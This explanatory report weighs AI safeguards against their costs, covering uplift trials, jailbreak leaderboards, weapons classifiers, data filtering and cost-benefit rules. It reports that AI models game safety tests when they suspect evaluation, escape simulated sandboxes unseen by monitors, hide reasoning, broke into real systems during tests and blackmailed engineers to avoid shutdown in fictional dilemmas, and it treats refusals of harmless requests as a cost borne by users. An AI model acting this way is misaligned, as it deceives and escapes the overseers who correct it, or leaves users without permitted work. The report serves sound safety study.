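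Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The difference could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with a model that cuts a novice's chances by three quarters or one that more than doubles them. The trial therefore leaves a range for the table's fourth step that spans roughly a factor of ten.

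Some of the other results favoured AI. Among the participants with AI, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it, and they succeeded about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is the most useful one in the paper for a risk model, because its upper end makes a fivefold or tenfold effect on a typical task implausible for these people and these models.

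The trial was too small to answer its main question reliably because far fewer people succeeded than expected. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Any risk model that relies on expert judgement could contain similar errors, although in this case the forecasts overestimated the danger.

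The null result also does not show what better models or more skilled users could do. Participants had trouble getting accurate answers from the models, 40% of those with AI never showed a model a picture of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues did not study trained biologists, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, and they left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. They caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

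### What a clean test can establish

Developers can measure their own safeguards much more cheaply, by sending the model dangerous requests and counting failures. Suppose the model fails on a fraction p of requests. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester can then find the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

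If a system's failure rate were 3/n, it would have about a 5% chance of passing n trials without a failure, and at any higher rate the chance would be smaller. After n clean trials, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For example, 300 clean trials show at that confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 100. To show that it is below 1 in 100,000, the tester needs about 300,000 clean trials, or about 474,000 trials if one of them fails.

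Running 300,000 trials costs $3,000 for short questions that cost a cent each to ask and check, but $6 million for long AI agent tasks at $20 each, which is four times the yearly price of safeguard B. The result may still fall short of what the developer needs, because a model that handles a billion dangerous requests a year and fails on 1 in 100,000 of them fails 10,000 times a year.

The formula also assumes that someone notices every failure. If the checker misses half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how a search can miss rare failures. In July 2026 the company searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did) and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into outside organisations' real computer systems during security tests. A fourth case was in a batch of transcripts that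 the search had overlooked. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed them, and found the same four cases and nothing else as serious.

Most of the 481 million runs showed no sign that the model could have reached the internet, so it would be misleading to divide the four failures by that total and report a failure rate below 1 in 100 million. All four failures also happened in tests built by the same outside partner, which had told the model that it was in a simulation while a configuration error connected it to the real internet. Trials that share a cause of failure like this are not independent. Similarly, a tester who asks 300 questions 1,000 times each has run 300,000 trials but has learned little about how the model would answer a 301st question.

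### Attackers who adapt

Attackers look for requests that work and then repeat them, so a model that fails on 1 in 100,000 requests in a random test may fail almost every time once someone has found its weak point. Some testers therefore now estimate how much effort it takes to find one.

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), who work with the research organisation FAR.AI, did this for four leading models in July 2026. They looked for "universal jailbreaks", which they define as techniques that defeat a model's safeguards on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. They tested 1,000 randomly assembled techniques and 500 assembled by experts, all from publicly known ingredients and a few of their own.

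| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random techniques | Among 500 expert-guided techniques | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | only a lower bound |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | only a lower bound |

About 6% of the random techniques worked on Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the experts' techniques. A developer that tested only with random techniques would have badly underestimated what a skilled attacker could do. The experts mostly exploited the same weaknesses the random search had found, which suggests that developers can use even cheap automated tests to decide where to start repairs.

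The two zeros are reassuring, within limits. By the 3/n rule, no successes in 1,000 random attempts means that fewer than about 0.3% of such techniques work. But the ingredients can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so 300,000 combinations could still work. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to a particular model's responses, which are often more powerful. They describe their test as a minimum standard: failing it shows that a model lacks good protection, but an insecure model may still pass.

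A price in dollars is easier to compare across models than a failure rate, and it helps show who could afford the attack, but it is not a probability of harm. Timm and colleagues report that the cost varies more than a hundredfold between models, so their lower bound for the best-protected one is at least several thousand dollars. That might deter a teenager, but not a criminal gang that expects to earn millions. Only the first person to find the technique has to pay this cost. If that person publishes it, everyone else can use it for free until the developer fixes the model. Different ways of calculating the cost changed the dollar amounts but not the ranking of the models, so the ranking is more reliable.

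### Models that suspect a test

The 3/n rule also depends on the model behaving the same way in tests as in real use. Bengio and colleagues warned in February 2026 that models increasingly distinguish between the two. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models within months.

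The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release. In 96% of runs in one of its tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网 on the institute's findings. In the worst case, a model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test. Of 300,000 clean trials, only the 4% without suspicion, or 12,000, would then carry information about real use, and the bound would be 1 in 4,000 instead of 1 in 100,000. A model may suspect a test without acting on the suspicion, though, so the true loss of evidence is probably smaller.

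Researchers have only begun to measure how much the suspicion changes behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. If an ordinary safety test were as easy to recognise as the task was with that line, it would understate Fable 5.2's cheating by a factor of about five. The experiment covered one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

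OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found an error in the opposite direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, they compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was right and in the other when it was wrong. A model that misreads the purpose of a test may therefore look more dangerous than it is, and a developer needs to know the direction of the error before adding a safety margin to test results.

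cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that Anthropic linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by its model Mythos 5.2 in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, another recent model. The company published little about whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much, so an outsider can't correct the test results for this effect.

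### Monitoring in real use

Watching models at work avoids some of these problems, because the developer sees real requests and behaviour. A common method is to have one AI model review another's actions and written reasoning, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's figures, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties this method relies on are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

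One assumption is that models need to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. AISI gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write out any working. Earlier models could solve problems that take a strong competition student up to about six minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved ones that take about 40 minutes. A model that can do this much without writing anything down leaves less for a monitor to read. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not test how often models hide their reasoning in ordinary use.

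The institute also told models to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. 凤凰网 notes that the 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. The tested version had its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

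Such results mean that a measurement of monitoring's effectiveness is valid in a risk estimate only for a limited time. If safeguard B catches half of the criminal groups this year, the developer must test it again before using 0.5 in the estimate for next year's model. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) nevertheless treats monitors as a core part of oversight, because developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will behave as intended.

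### When better evidence is worth its price

Good evidence is expensive and takes time to produce. Participants in the novice trial attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, a total of more than 22,000 hours of paid time, not counting staff, equipment and laboratory space. By the standard formula for comparing two percentages, a trial with a 90% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% would need roughly 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as this trial had. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the trial ended, and by then the companies had released newer models.

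A study is worth paying for only if its result could change a decision. Suppose the imaginary developer from earlier uses plain cost-benefit analysis. It believes there is an 80% chance that the inherent risk of the attack is 1 in 1,000 a year and a 20% chance that it is 1 in 100. The table shows how much expected harm each safeguard would prevent per year in each case, if the developer adds them in order.

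| Safeguard | Yearly cost | Harm prevented if the risk is 1 in 1,000 | Harm prevented if the risk is 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, filter on requests | $0.3 million | $0.5 million | $5 million |
| B, monitoring of accounts | $1.5 million | $0.25 million | $2.5 million |
| C, vetted customers only | $20 million | $0.225 million | $2.25 million |

Safeguard A is worth buying in both cases and C in neither, so a study would not change those decisions. The developer should install A at once instead of waiting for better evidence. The decision about B depends on the true risk. On average B would prevent $0.7 million of harm, less than it costs, so without a study the developer would leave it out. A perfectly reliable study would have a 20% chance of revealing the higher risk, and the developer would then gain $1 million a year by adding B. Such a study is therefore worth $200,000 for each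 year its result stays valid, and a less reliable one is worth less.

The acceptance rule affects this calculation. Under ALARP with a disproportion factor of 10, the developer would buy A and B in either case, and the study's result would determine whether it also had to buy C for $20 million a year. A company in that position has a strong motive to commission a study and an equally strong motive to have it find a low risk, so regulators have reason to ask who designed it. Two of the novice trial's funders, one of them an association of AI companies, each had a seat on the advisory board. However, the funders had no authority over the design, and the researchers registered their main outcome in advance.

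Tests that show the developer what to fix can be worth more than the calculation above suggests, because they help reduce the risk as well as measure it. But more trials of the same kind add little once a model can detect them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) therefore combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, simulated deployment, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Each method misses some failures that another may catch.

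Sometimes a simple safeguard is better value than any of this. Anthropic's four break-ins all depended on an internet connection that should not have been there. Checking that the test machines were offline would probably have prevented them, at far less expense than searching 481 million transcripts.

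## Measuring what a safeguard costs and what it achieves

The imaginary developer knew that its filter cost $300,000 a year and halved the risk. Real developers have to measure the cost and the risk reduction, and they rarely publish both for the same safeguard. Anthropic has come close to publishing both for the filters that stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

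### Anthropic's weapons filters

The filters are classifiers, smaller AI models that sort text into harmful and harmless. Anthropic calls them Constitutional Classifiers because it trains them on artificial examples based on a "constitution", a written set of rules about what the model may say on a subject. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four systems that the company built one after another.

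The earlier system used one classifier to check the user's request and another to check Claude's answer without the request. Attackers found ways past both, so Anthropic replaced them with a single classifier that checks the answer together with the request while Claude is still writing. This took 50% more compute because a larger model had to check every answer.

The two-stage system saves money by running the large classifier on only a tenth of traffic. A small classifier, about a third of the size, screens everything and passes on the most suspicious requests. For every dollar it would cost to run the large classifier on all traffic, the two-stage system costs about 43 cents, 33 for the small classifier and 10 for the large one. The small classifier never refuses requests, so engineers can make it very sensitive without annoying users. Part of the saving came from a newer, better-engineered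 large classifier, which cut the cost threefold by itself.

The final system replaces the small classifier with a probe, which reuses work that Claude has already done. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), Claude computes many internal numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation a by a fixed weight w and adds up the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Engineers choose the weights and the constant b so that harmful exchanges get high scores. The system averages the scores of neighbouring tokens so that one odd word does not trigger it. For Gemma 3 27B, a medium-sized model from Google, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. Anthropic's probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a large classifier, and the system then combines the two scores. The probe and the classifier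 tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more attacks than either does alone.

Anthropic tested each system by paying outsiders to attack it, a practice known as red-teaming. A weakness is serious if it lets an attacker get answers to at least six of eight test questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost (earlier system = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Weaknesses per thousand queries | 95% confidence interval | Real traffic refused |
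|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.001 to 0.032 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003 to 0.021 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 | 0.050% |

The final system adds much less computation than the earlier one in the table, which is easy to verify because a developer can measure computation directly. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its filters increased the computation needed to run the model by 23%. If the earlier system also added 23%, the final system adds about 0.8%.

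### Whether the protection improved

The evidence that the final system is also harder to defeat is much weaker. Its rate of serious weaknesses is less than a third of the earlier system's, but that rate is based on a single discovery. The confidence intervals in the table, which assume that testers find weaknesses at random and independently, all overlap.

Two systems can differ in strength even when their intervals overlap, so it is better to compare the counts directly. If the final system were as weak as the earlier one, a result at least this favourable to it would still occur about 15% of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 weaknesses in 993,000 queries. If they were no stronger than the earlier system, a gap at least that large in their favour would occur about 4% or 5% of the time. The newer designs are therefore probably stronger as a group, but there is too little data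 to rank them against one another. These figures understate the uncertainty, because one tester may send thousands of similar queries to test a single idea.

A larger trial could show whether the difference between the final system and the earlier one is due to chance. If testers sent the final system a million queries and found five weaknesses, a difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The final system's trial took an estimated 1,736 hours, so a million queries would take about 8,800 hours at the same pace.

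The trials also differed in ways that could bias the comparison. The earlier system protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two protected Claude Opus 4, and the final one protected Claude Sonnet 4.5. Before testing the two-stage system, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave the testers sample questions with marking schemes, and raised the top reward to $35,000. Better-informed and better-paid testers should find more weaknesses per query, which would make the newer systems look worse than they are. But Anthropic cut the rewards for attacks that worked on fewer questions, so some testers may not have pursued attacks that worked on six or seven.

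A more serious problem is that the paid testers may not resemble the most dangerous attackers. None of them found an attack that got detailed answers to all eight questions from the two-stage system. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal attacks, although they needed automated tools and considerable effort. The rate in the table describes the average tester, but the best attackers matter more when the harm is rare and severe.

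The rate can also miss a benefit, because attacks that get past a filter often make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks of the kind that had beaten the earlier system, and Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. A filter that forces attackers to use such methods gives some protection even when it fails. But the drop varied a lot between the two attacks, so a developer can't count on it.

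### The cost to users

The final system refuses 0.05% of real traffic, compared with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its filters in 2025. At 100 million requests a day, refusals would fall from 380,000 to 50,000. Little of that drop comes from the new designs, because the earlier system in the table, which uses the 2025 design, refused only 0.073%, or 73,000 a day. The final system also refuses more than the two systems before it.

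Suppose the 100 million requests come from 10 million people. If refusals were spread evenly, about one user in 200 would have a request refused each day. In practice, refusals are concentrated among people whose work resembles the forbidden subject. If 100,000 of the users were life scientists and they received half of the refusals, each would have a request refused every four days on average, while everyone else would go more than a year between refusals. The probe may make this worse, since it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Some refusals are correct, but the refusal rate alone does not show how many.

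The next table adds these losses to the computing cost, assuming that running the model costs one cent per request, that the earlier system's filters add 23% to this, and that each refusal wastes five minutes of someone's time, worth $2.50 at $30 an hour.

| System | Refusals per day | Users' lost time per day | Computing for filters per day | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | 73,000 | $182,500 | $230,000 | $412,500 |
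| Single classifier | 38,000 | $95,000 | $345,000 | $440,000 |
| Two-stage system | 36,000 | $90,000 | $64,000 | $154,000 |
| Final system | 50,000 | $125,000 | $8,000 | $133,000 |

Under these assumptions, users bear about 94% of the final system's cost. If each refusal costs users more than about $4, the two-stage system becomes cheaper overall than the final system, because it blocks 14,000 fewer requests a day. A developer that considered only its own computing bill would choose the final system however much refusals cost users.

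Neither table includes the cost of engineering. Anthropic had to train several generations of classifiers and run a large testing programme. Its engineers also learned that bugs in the software around a classifier can let attacks through, so a developer has to pay to test the whole product as well as the classifier.

### Cheap filters

Some filters cost almost nothing to run. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared classifiers that run on ordinary processors with ones that need a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI models. The cheapest, an SVM and LightGBM, mainly count words and phrases. All five classifiers in the table caught between 95% and 97% of attacks similar to their training examples. The researchers then tested them on attacks from five collections they had left out of training.

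| Classifier | Cost per million requests | Unfamiliar attacks caught | Harmless prompts wrongly flagged, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | $0.17 | 27% | about 7 |
| LightGBM | $2.77 | 26% | about 4 |
| Mamba-130M | $6.80 | 97.5% | about 41 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | $7.68 | 48% | about 19 |
| Gemma-2B | $13.54 | 67% | about 22 |

The last column is calculated from the accuracy figures that Majhi and colleagues report. Mamba-130M, a small neural network, caught nearly every unfamiliar attack but also flagged about four in ten harmless prompts. The false alarm rates are rough because this test included only 100 harmless prompts.

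Cost per request is a poor reason to choose between these classifiers. At 100 million requests a day, the cheapest would cost $17 a day and the most expensive $1,354, while the model itself would cost $1 million at a cent per request. False refusals matter far more. Even on prompts similar to their training examples, the classifiers flagged roughly 2.5% to 4% of the harmless ones. At those rates, they would block at least 2.5 million harmless requests a day, 50 times as many as Anthropic's final system refuses in total. A developer could set them to block fewer requests, but they would then miss more attacks.

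A cheap classifier can still be useful as the first stage of a larger system if it passes on the requests it can't classify reliably. The word-counting classifiers confidently marked 72% of the unfamiliar attacks as harmless, so those attacks would never have reached a second stage. When Majhi and colleagues put LightGBM in front of Mamba-130M, the pair cost $3.58 per million requests, about half the price of Mamba-130M alone, but caught only about 40% of the unfamiliar attacks. Anthropic avoided this problem by setting its small classifier to flag the vast majority of known attacks, which also sent more harmless traffic to the large one.

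### Stacked filters

Developers often put several filters in a row and expect each to catch what the others miss. If two filters miss fractions p₁ and p₂ of the same set of attacks, the fraction that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. Two independent filters that each miss 10% would together miss 1%. If their failures have a correlation of 0.5, they miss 5.5%.

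Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, a small and weakly protected model from 2023. Without a safeguard, their main attack succeeded in 74% of attempts. A guard model, an AI model trained to classify requests and answers, reduced this to 3%. The next best safeguard, which runs the model on four altered copies of each request and takes a vote, reduced it only to 65%. The other five made no measurable difference. The voting method therefore takes several times as much computation as running the model without a safeguard, and prevents about 12% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, compared with about 96% for the guard model.

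The full stack also refused 83% of harmless prompts, far more than the 60% Alotaibi and Ahmed predicted from measurements of each safeguard alone. Many of these prompts were harmless counterparts of dangerous ones, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals. The prediction error matters more than the refusal rate itself, because a developer who relies on separate measurements may badly underestimate how often a stack refuses harmless requests.

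The separate measurements also overstated the protection. Wherever the data were good enough to compare, more attacks got through the assembled safeguards than those measurements had predicted. Even the guard model's score varied with the attack method, since one method got past it 3% of the time and another got past it 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search effort. These models were small and old, and a modern system may behave differently. Developers can check by attacking the complete system as users will encounter it.

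### Removing dangerous knowledge

Filters do not help once a developer publishes a model's weights (the files that let anyone run and change it), because users can leave the filters out. The developer can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, but the main drawback is that the model becomes less capable.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI measured the effect of a safeguard in Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model it introduced in October 2026 and planned to release with open weights. The model had become better at breaking into software as training progressed, although Moonshot had not deliberately taught it hacking. Maier (2026) describes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* how the company traced this ability to security material in two later stages of training and removed the material from both, while keeping general programming tasks. Moonshot then used real, recently disclosed flaws in software such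 as the Linux kernel to compare the released model with a version trained on the security material. The latter solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released model solved 81%.

The removal only slightly reduced what an attacker can do. It prevented about one success in ten, although it also doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. If all the tasks were equally hard and each attempt were independent, an attacker could make up the difference with one or two more attempts. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved only 33.3% of the tasks (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*), so the removal cancelled about a sixth of the increase from one model to the next.

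Moonshot judges the result against what others already offer. It aimed to avoid open weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to a statement quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). A rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test, so K3.1 Pro stayed below a level that attackers could already reach.

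It is less clear how much the removal reduced the model's other abilities. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. This shows that K3.1 Pro programs well, but not whether it would have done better with the missing material. The removal also affects defenders. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations find flaws in their own software, and a model that is worse at exploiting flaws is probably less useful for that work.

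Filtering can achieve much more when it starts before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and removed text related to biological weapons from the data. A simple program first searched for suspicious terms and passed more than 90% of documents without further checks. In one version, a small classifier then checked the flagged documents, and in another, the researchers discarded them all.

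The classifier used 0.83% as much computing as training the model did. The computing needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, while the computing needed for training also rises with the size of the model, so the percentage should be even smaller for a larger model. Filtering therefore seems to need much less computing than the size of the datasets would suggest. The developer still has to decide what to remove before training begins, and a mistake may mean training the model again.

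The filtered models scored close to chance on one test of knowledge related to biological weapons. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. This took 10,000 steps and about 17 hours on two GPUs, and the models still had much less of this knowledge than an unfiltered one. Attackers can usually undo other protections for open models within a few hundred steps, which would take less than an hour at that speed.

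The protection fails if the user supplies the missing information, for example through a search tool. A second method, which disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, helped with this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss of unrelated abilities in tests of 53 subjects outside biology, as well as school and college biology. They excluded virology and medical genetics because both overlap with the material they had removed. That is reasonable for judging side effects, but it leaves unmeasured the loss to virologists and geneticists, the harmless users with the most to lose. The stricter filter removed more than 8% of all documents, many of them probably harmless, because the researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little.

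Filtering probably worked better here than for Moonshot for two reasons. Kimi K3.1 Pro was built on Kimi K3, which had already been trained on its own data, so Moonshot filtered only the later training data. Hacking also draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep, whereas many of the questions about biological weapons depend on particular facts.

### Safety training and what it changes

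Safety training adds no cost per request, but it can reduce the quality of every answer. Studies of this "safety tax" in 2025 found that safety training can weaken models that write out their reasoning. A developer can measure this loss in quality by training two copies of a model that differ only in safety training and comparing them on tasks unrelated to safety.

Even a small loss of accuracy can do more harm than refusals. Suppose safety training lowers a model's success on difficult problems from 80% to 76%, and a tenth of 100 million daily requests involve such problems. The model would then give 400,000 more wrong answers a day, eight times the number of requests that Anthropic's final system refuses. Users notice a refusal, but may never find out that the model would have answered correctly without the safety training.

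A developer also has to check that the training changed the behaviour it cares about, not just the score on one test. Anthropic had earlier found that models from several companies sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of correcting this in older Claude models. Training on cases similar to the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though giving advice is a different task. Training on documents about how Claude should act and why also helped, as did training on stories in which AI systems behave well.

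Training on cases similar to the test could easily look like the best value if a developer divided its cost by the improvement in the test score, even though it might have almost no effect on real behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this error by using a second kind of test that did not resemble the training. The same precaution would help with filters, which developers can also tune to a familiar set of attacks.

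The same training examples can affect two models differently, depending on what each learned before. Anthropic researchers trained one model on documents that linked its cheese preferences to affordability, and another on documents that linked them to support for American products. They then trained both on the same conversations about cheese. The first model came to favour affordable things in general, and the second came to favour American ones. A developer therefore can't assume that safety training with a known cost and effect on one model will have the same effect on the next.

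### Cost per unit of risk removed

To compare safeguards as different as a filter and a change in the training data, a developer can divide the yearly cost of each by the yearly harm it prevents:

cost per unit of risk removed = (developer's cost + users' losses) ÷ (κ × risk before the safeguard)

Here κ is the share of the risk that the safeguard removes, with all the other safeguards in place. The developer spreads one-off costs, such as filtering the training data, over the years the model will be in use. It then adds running costs and puts a price on false refusals and lost ability.

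Safeguard A, the imaginary developer's filter, passed a plain cost-benefit test at 60 cents per dollar of harm prevented ($300,000 a year to halve an expected loss of $1 million). Now suppose it also blocks 1,000 harmless requests a day, each costing users $2.50 worth of time. Including that loss of about $910,000 a year raises the cost to about $2.40 per dollar of harm prevented, so the filter fails the test. If κ, the fraction of the expected loss that the filter prevents, could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.7, the cost could range from $1.70 to $6.10, and the developer should give that range instead of a single figure.

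κ is the hardest number to obtain, because red-team results measure the effort an attacker needs, not the harm prevented. Testers made about 53,000 queries for each serious weakness they found in Anthropic's earlier system, and 198,000 for the only one they found in the final system. If these rates are accurate and real attackers are as skilled as the testers, an attacker who gives up after 10,000 queries would succeed about 17% of the time against the earlier system and 5% against the final one, so the improvement has a κ of about 0.7. An attacker who sends a million queries would almost certainly succeed against both, so κ would be less than 0.01. The same red-team results can therefore mean a large reduction in risk or almost none, depending on how persistent attackers are.

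The calculation also fails when the measured effect might be zero. A 95% interval for the difference between Anthropic's earlier and final systems would include no improvement, and dividing by zero gives an infinite cost. The developer can then compare costs directly, as long as it has good reason to think the protection is no worse. Anthropic's final system does better on computing, but it does worse than the two-stage system on refusals.

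A safeguard's cost also depends on the safeguards around it. A large classifier that reads all traffic costs about 18 times as much as the same classifier reading only the 5.5% that a probe flags. The developer should price the classifier and probe together, because the classifier will look too expensive to use on its own, and the price of the probe alone leaves out the classifier that makes its flags useful.

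Measurements of a safeguard's cost and effectiveness also go out of date. Anthropic's computing cost fell more than fortyfold between the single classifier and the final system. The guard model that stopped nearly all attacks of one kind let through six times as many of another.

A safeguard with a low cost per unit of risk removed may remove little risk in total. A filter that costs $17 a day could have the best ratio of any safeguard and still miss most new attacks. Ratios help a developer decide which safeguard to buy first, but the developer also has to look at the total remaining risk before it stops buying.

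## Deciding when a company should stop spending

A developer that has bought its best-value safeguards still has to decide whether to buy more. Economists would have it keep spending as long as one more dollar on safety would lower the expected loss by more than a dollar, and stop once that reduction falls to a dollar. This is cost-benefit analysis, the reasoning behind the Hand test, applied to a budget that can grow in small steps.

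### The last dollar

Let z be yearly spending on safety, S(z) the chance of a harmful incident that year at that level of spending, and L the loss if the incident happens. The company wants the lowest possible value of

total cost = z + S(z) × L

Each extra dollar adds a dollar to z and reduces the expected loss, S(z) × L. The total is lowest where the two changes cancel out:

−S′(z) × L = 1

Here S′(z) is the slope of the risk curve, the change in probability for each extra dollar. It is negative because spending lowers the risk, and the minus sign in front makes the left side positive.

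Suppose the risk curve is S(z) = 0.1 ÷ (1 + z), with all amounts in millions of dollars. Without spending, the chance of an incident is 10% a year. The first million halves it, the next two million halve it again, and the next halving takes four million. If an incident would cost the company $100 million, the rule becomes

0.1 × 100 ÷ (1 + z)² = 1

so 1 + z is the square root of 10, and z is 2.16. The company spends $2.16 million a year and accepts a risk of 3.2%.

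| Yearly spending | Chance of an incident | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 10% | $10 million | $10 million |
| $1 million | 5% | $5 million | $6 million |
| $2.16 million | 3.2% | $3.16 million | $5.32 million |
| $4 million | 2% | $2 million | $6 million |
| $9 million | 1% | $1 million | $10 million |

The total changes little near its lowest point. Budgets of $1 million and $4 million both lead to a total of $6 million, but the chance of an incident is 5% with the smaller budget and 2% with the larger. A company unsure of its risk curve therefore loses little by spending somewhat too much, and the extra spending makes anyone else the incident would hurt much safer.

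Most real safeguards can't be bought in small increments, so the company has to evaluate each one as a whole, as the imaginary developer did with its filter and its monitoring team. It should also compare combinations, because two safeguards may be worth buying together even when neither is worth buying alone.

A company can use the rule to decide when to stop spending, but not whether to release the product. Even at the best level of spending, the risk in the example costs the company $5.32 million a year, so a product that earns less than that is not worth releasing.

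### The Gordon-Loeb model

The best-known version of this calculation comes from computer security. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a company should spend to protect a set of information, such as a customer list, from hackers. They studied two families of risk curves:

S(z) = v ÷ (αz + 1)^β  and  S(z) = v^(αz + 1)

The starting risk is v, and α and β determine how quickly spending reduces it. The example above belongs to the first family, with v = 0.1 and α = β = 1.

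For every curve in either family, the best level of spending is less than 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss the company would expect if it spent nothing. For curves with β = 1, the limit is 25%. In the example, if that expected loss is E million dollars, the best level of spending is √E − 1 million dollars. This share of E is largest when E is 4 and the company spends $1 million. The company with an expected loss of $10 million spends 22% of it, and one with an expected loss of $1 million or less spends nothing.

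The 37% figure has become a popular rule of thumb, but it depends on how risk falls as spending rises. *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (Willemson, 2006) considers threats that a company can eliminate completely for a finite sum. Suppose $10 million would remove the whole risk, and the probability of a loss is 0.1 × (1 − z/10)², where z is spending in millions of dollars. If the possible loss is $100 million, the company should spend $5 million, half of its expected loss. Willemson showed that the optimal spending can come arbitrarily close to 50% of the expected loss under all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions, and close to 100% if one smoothness condition is relaxed. Nobody has measured the risk curve for a major AI hazard, so a developer cannot cite the 37% figure as a reason to stop.

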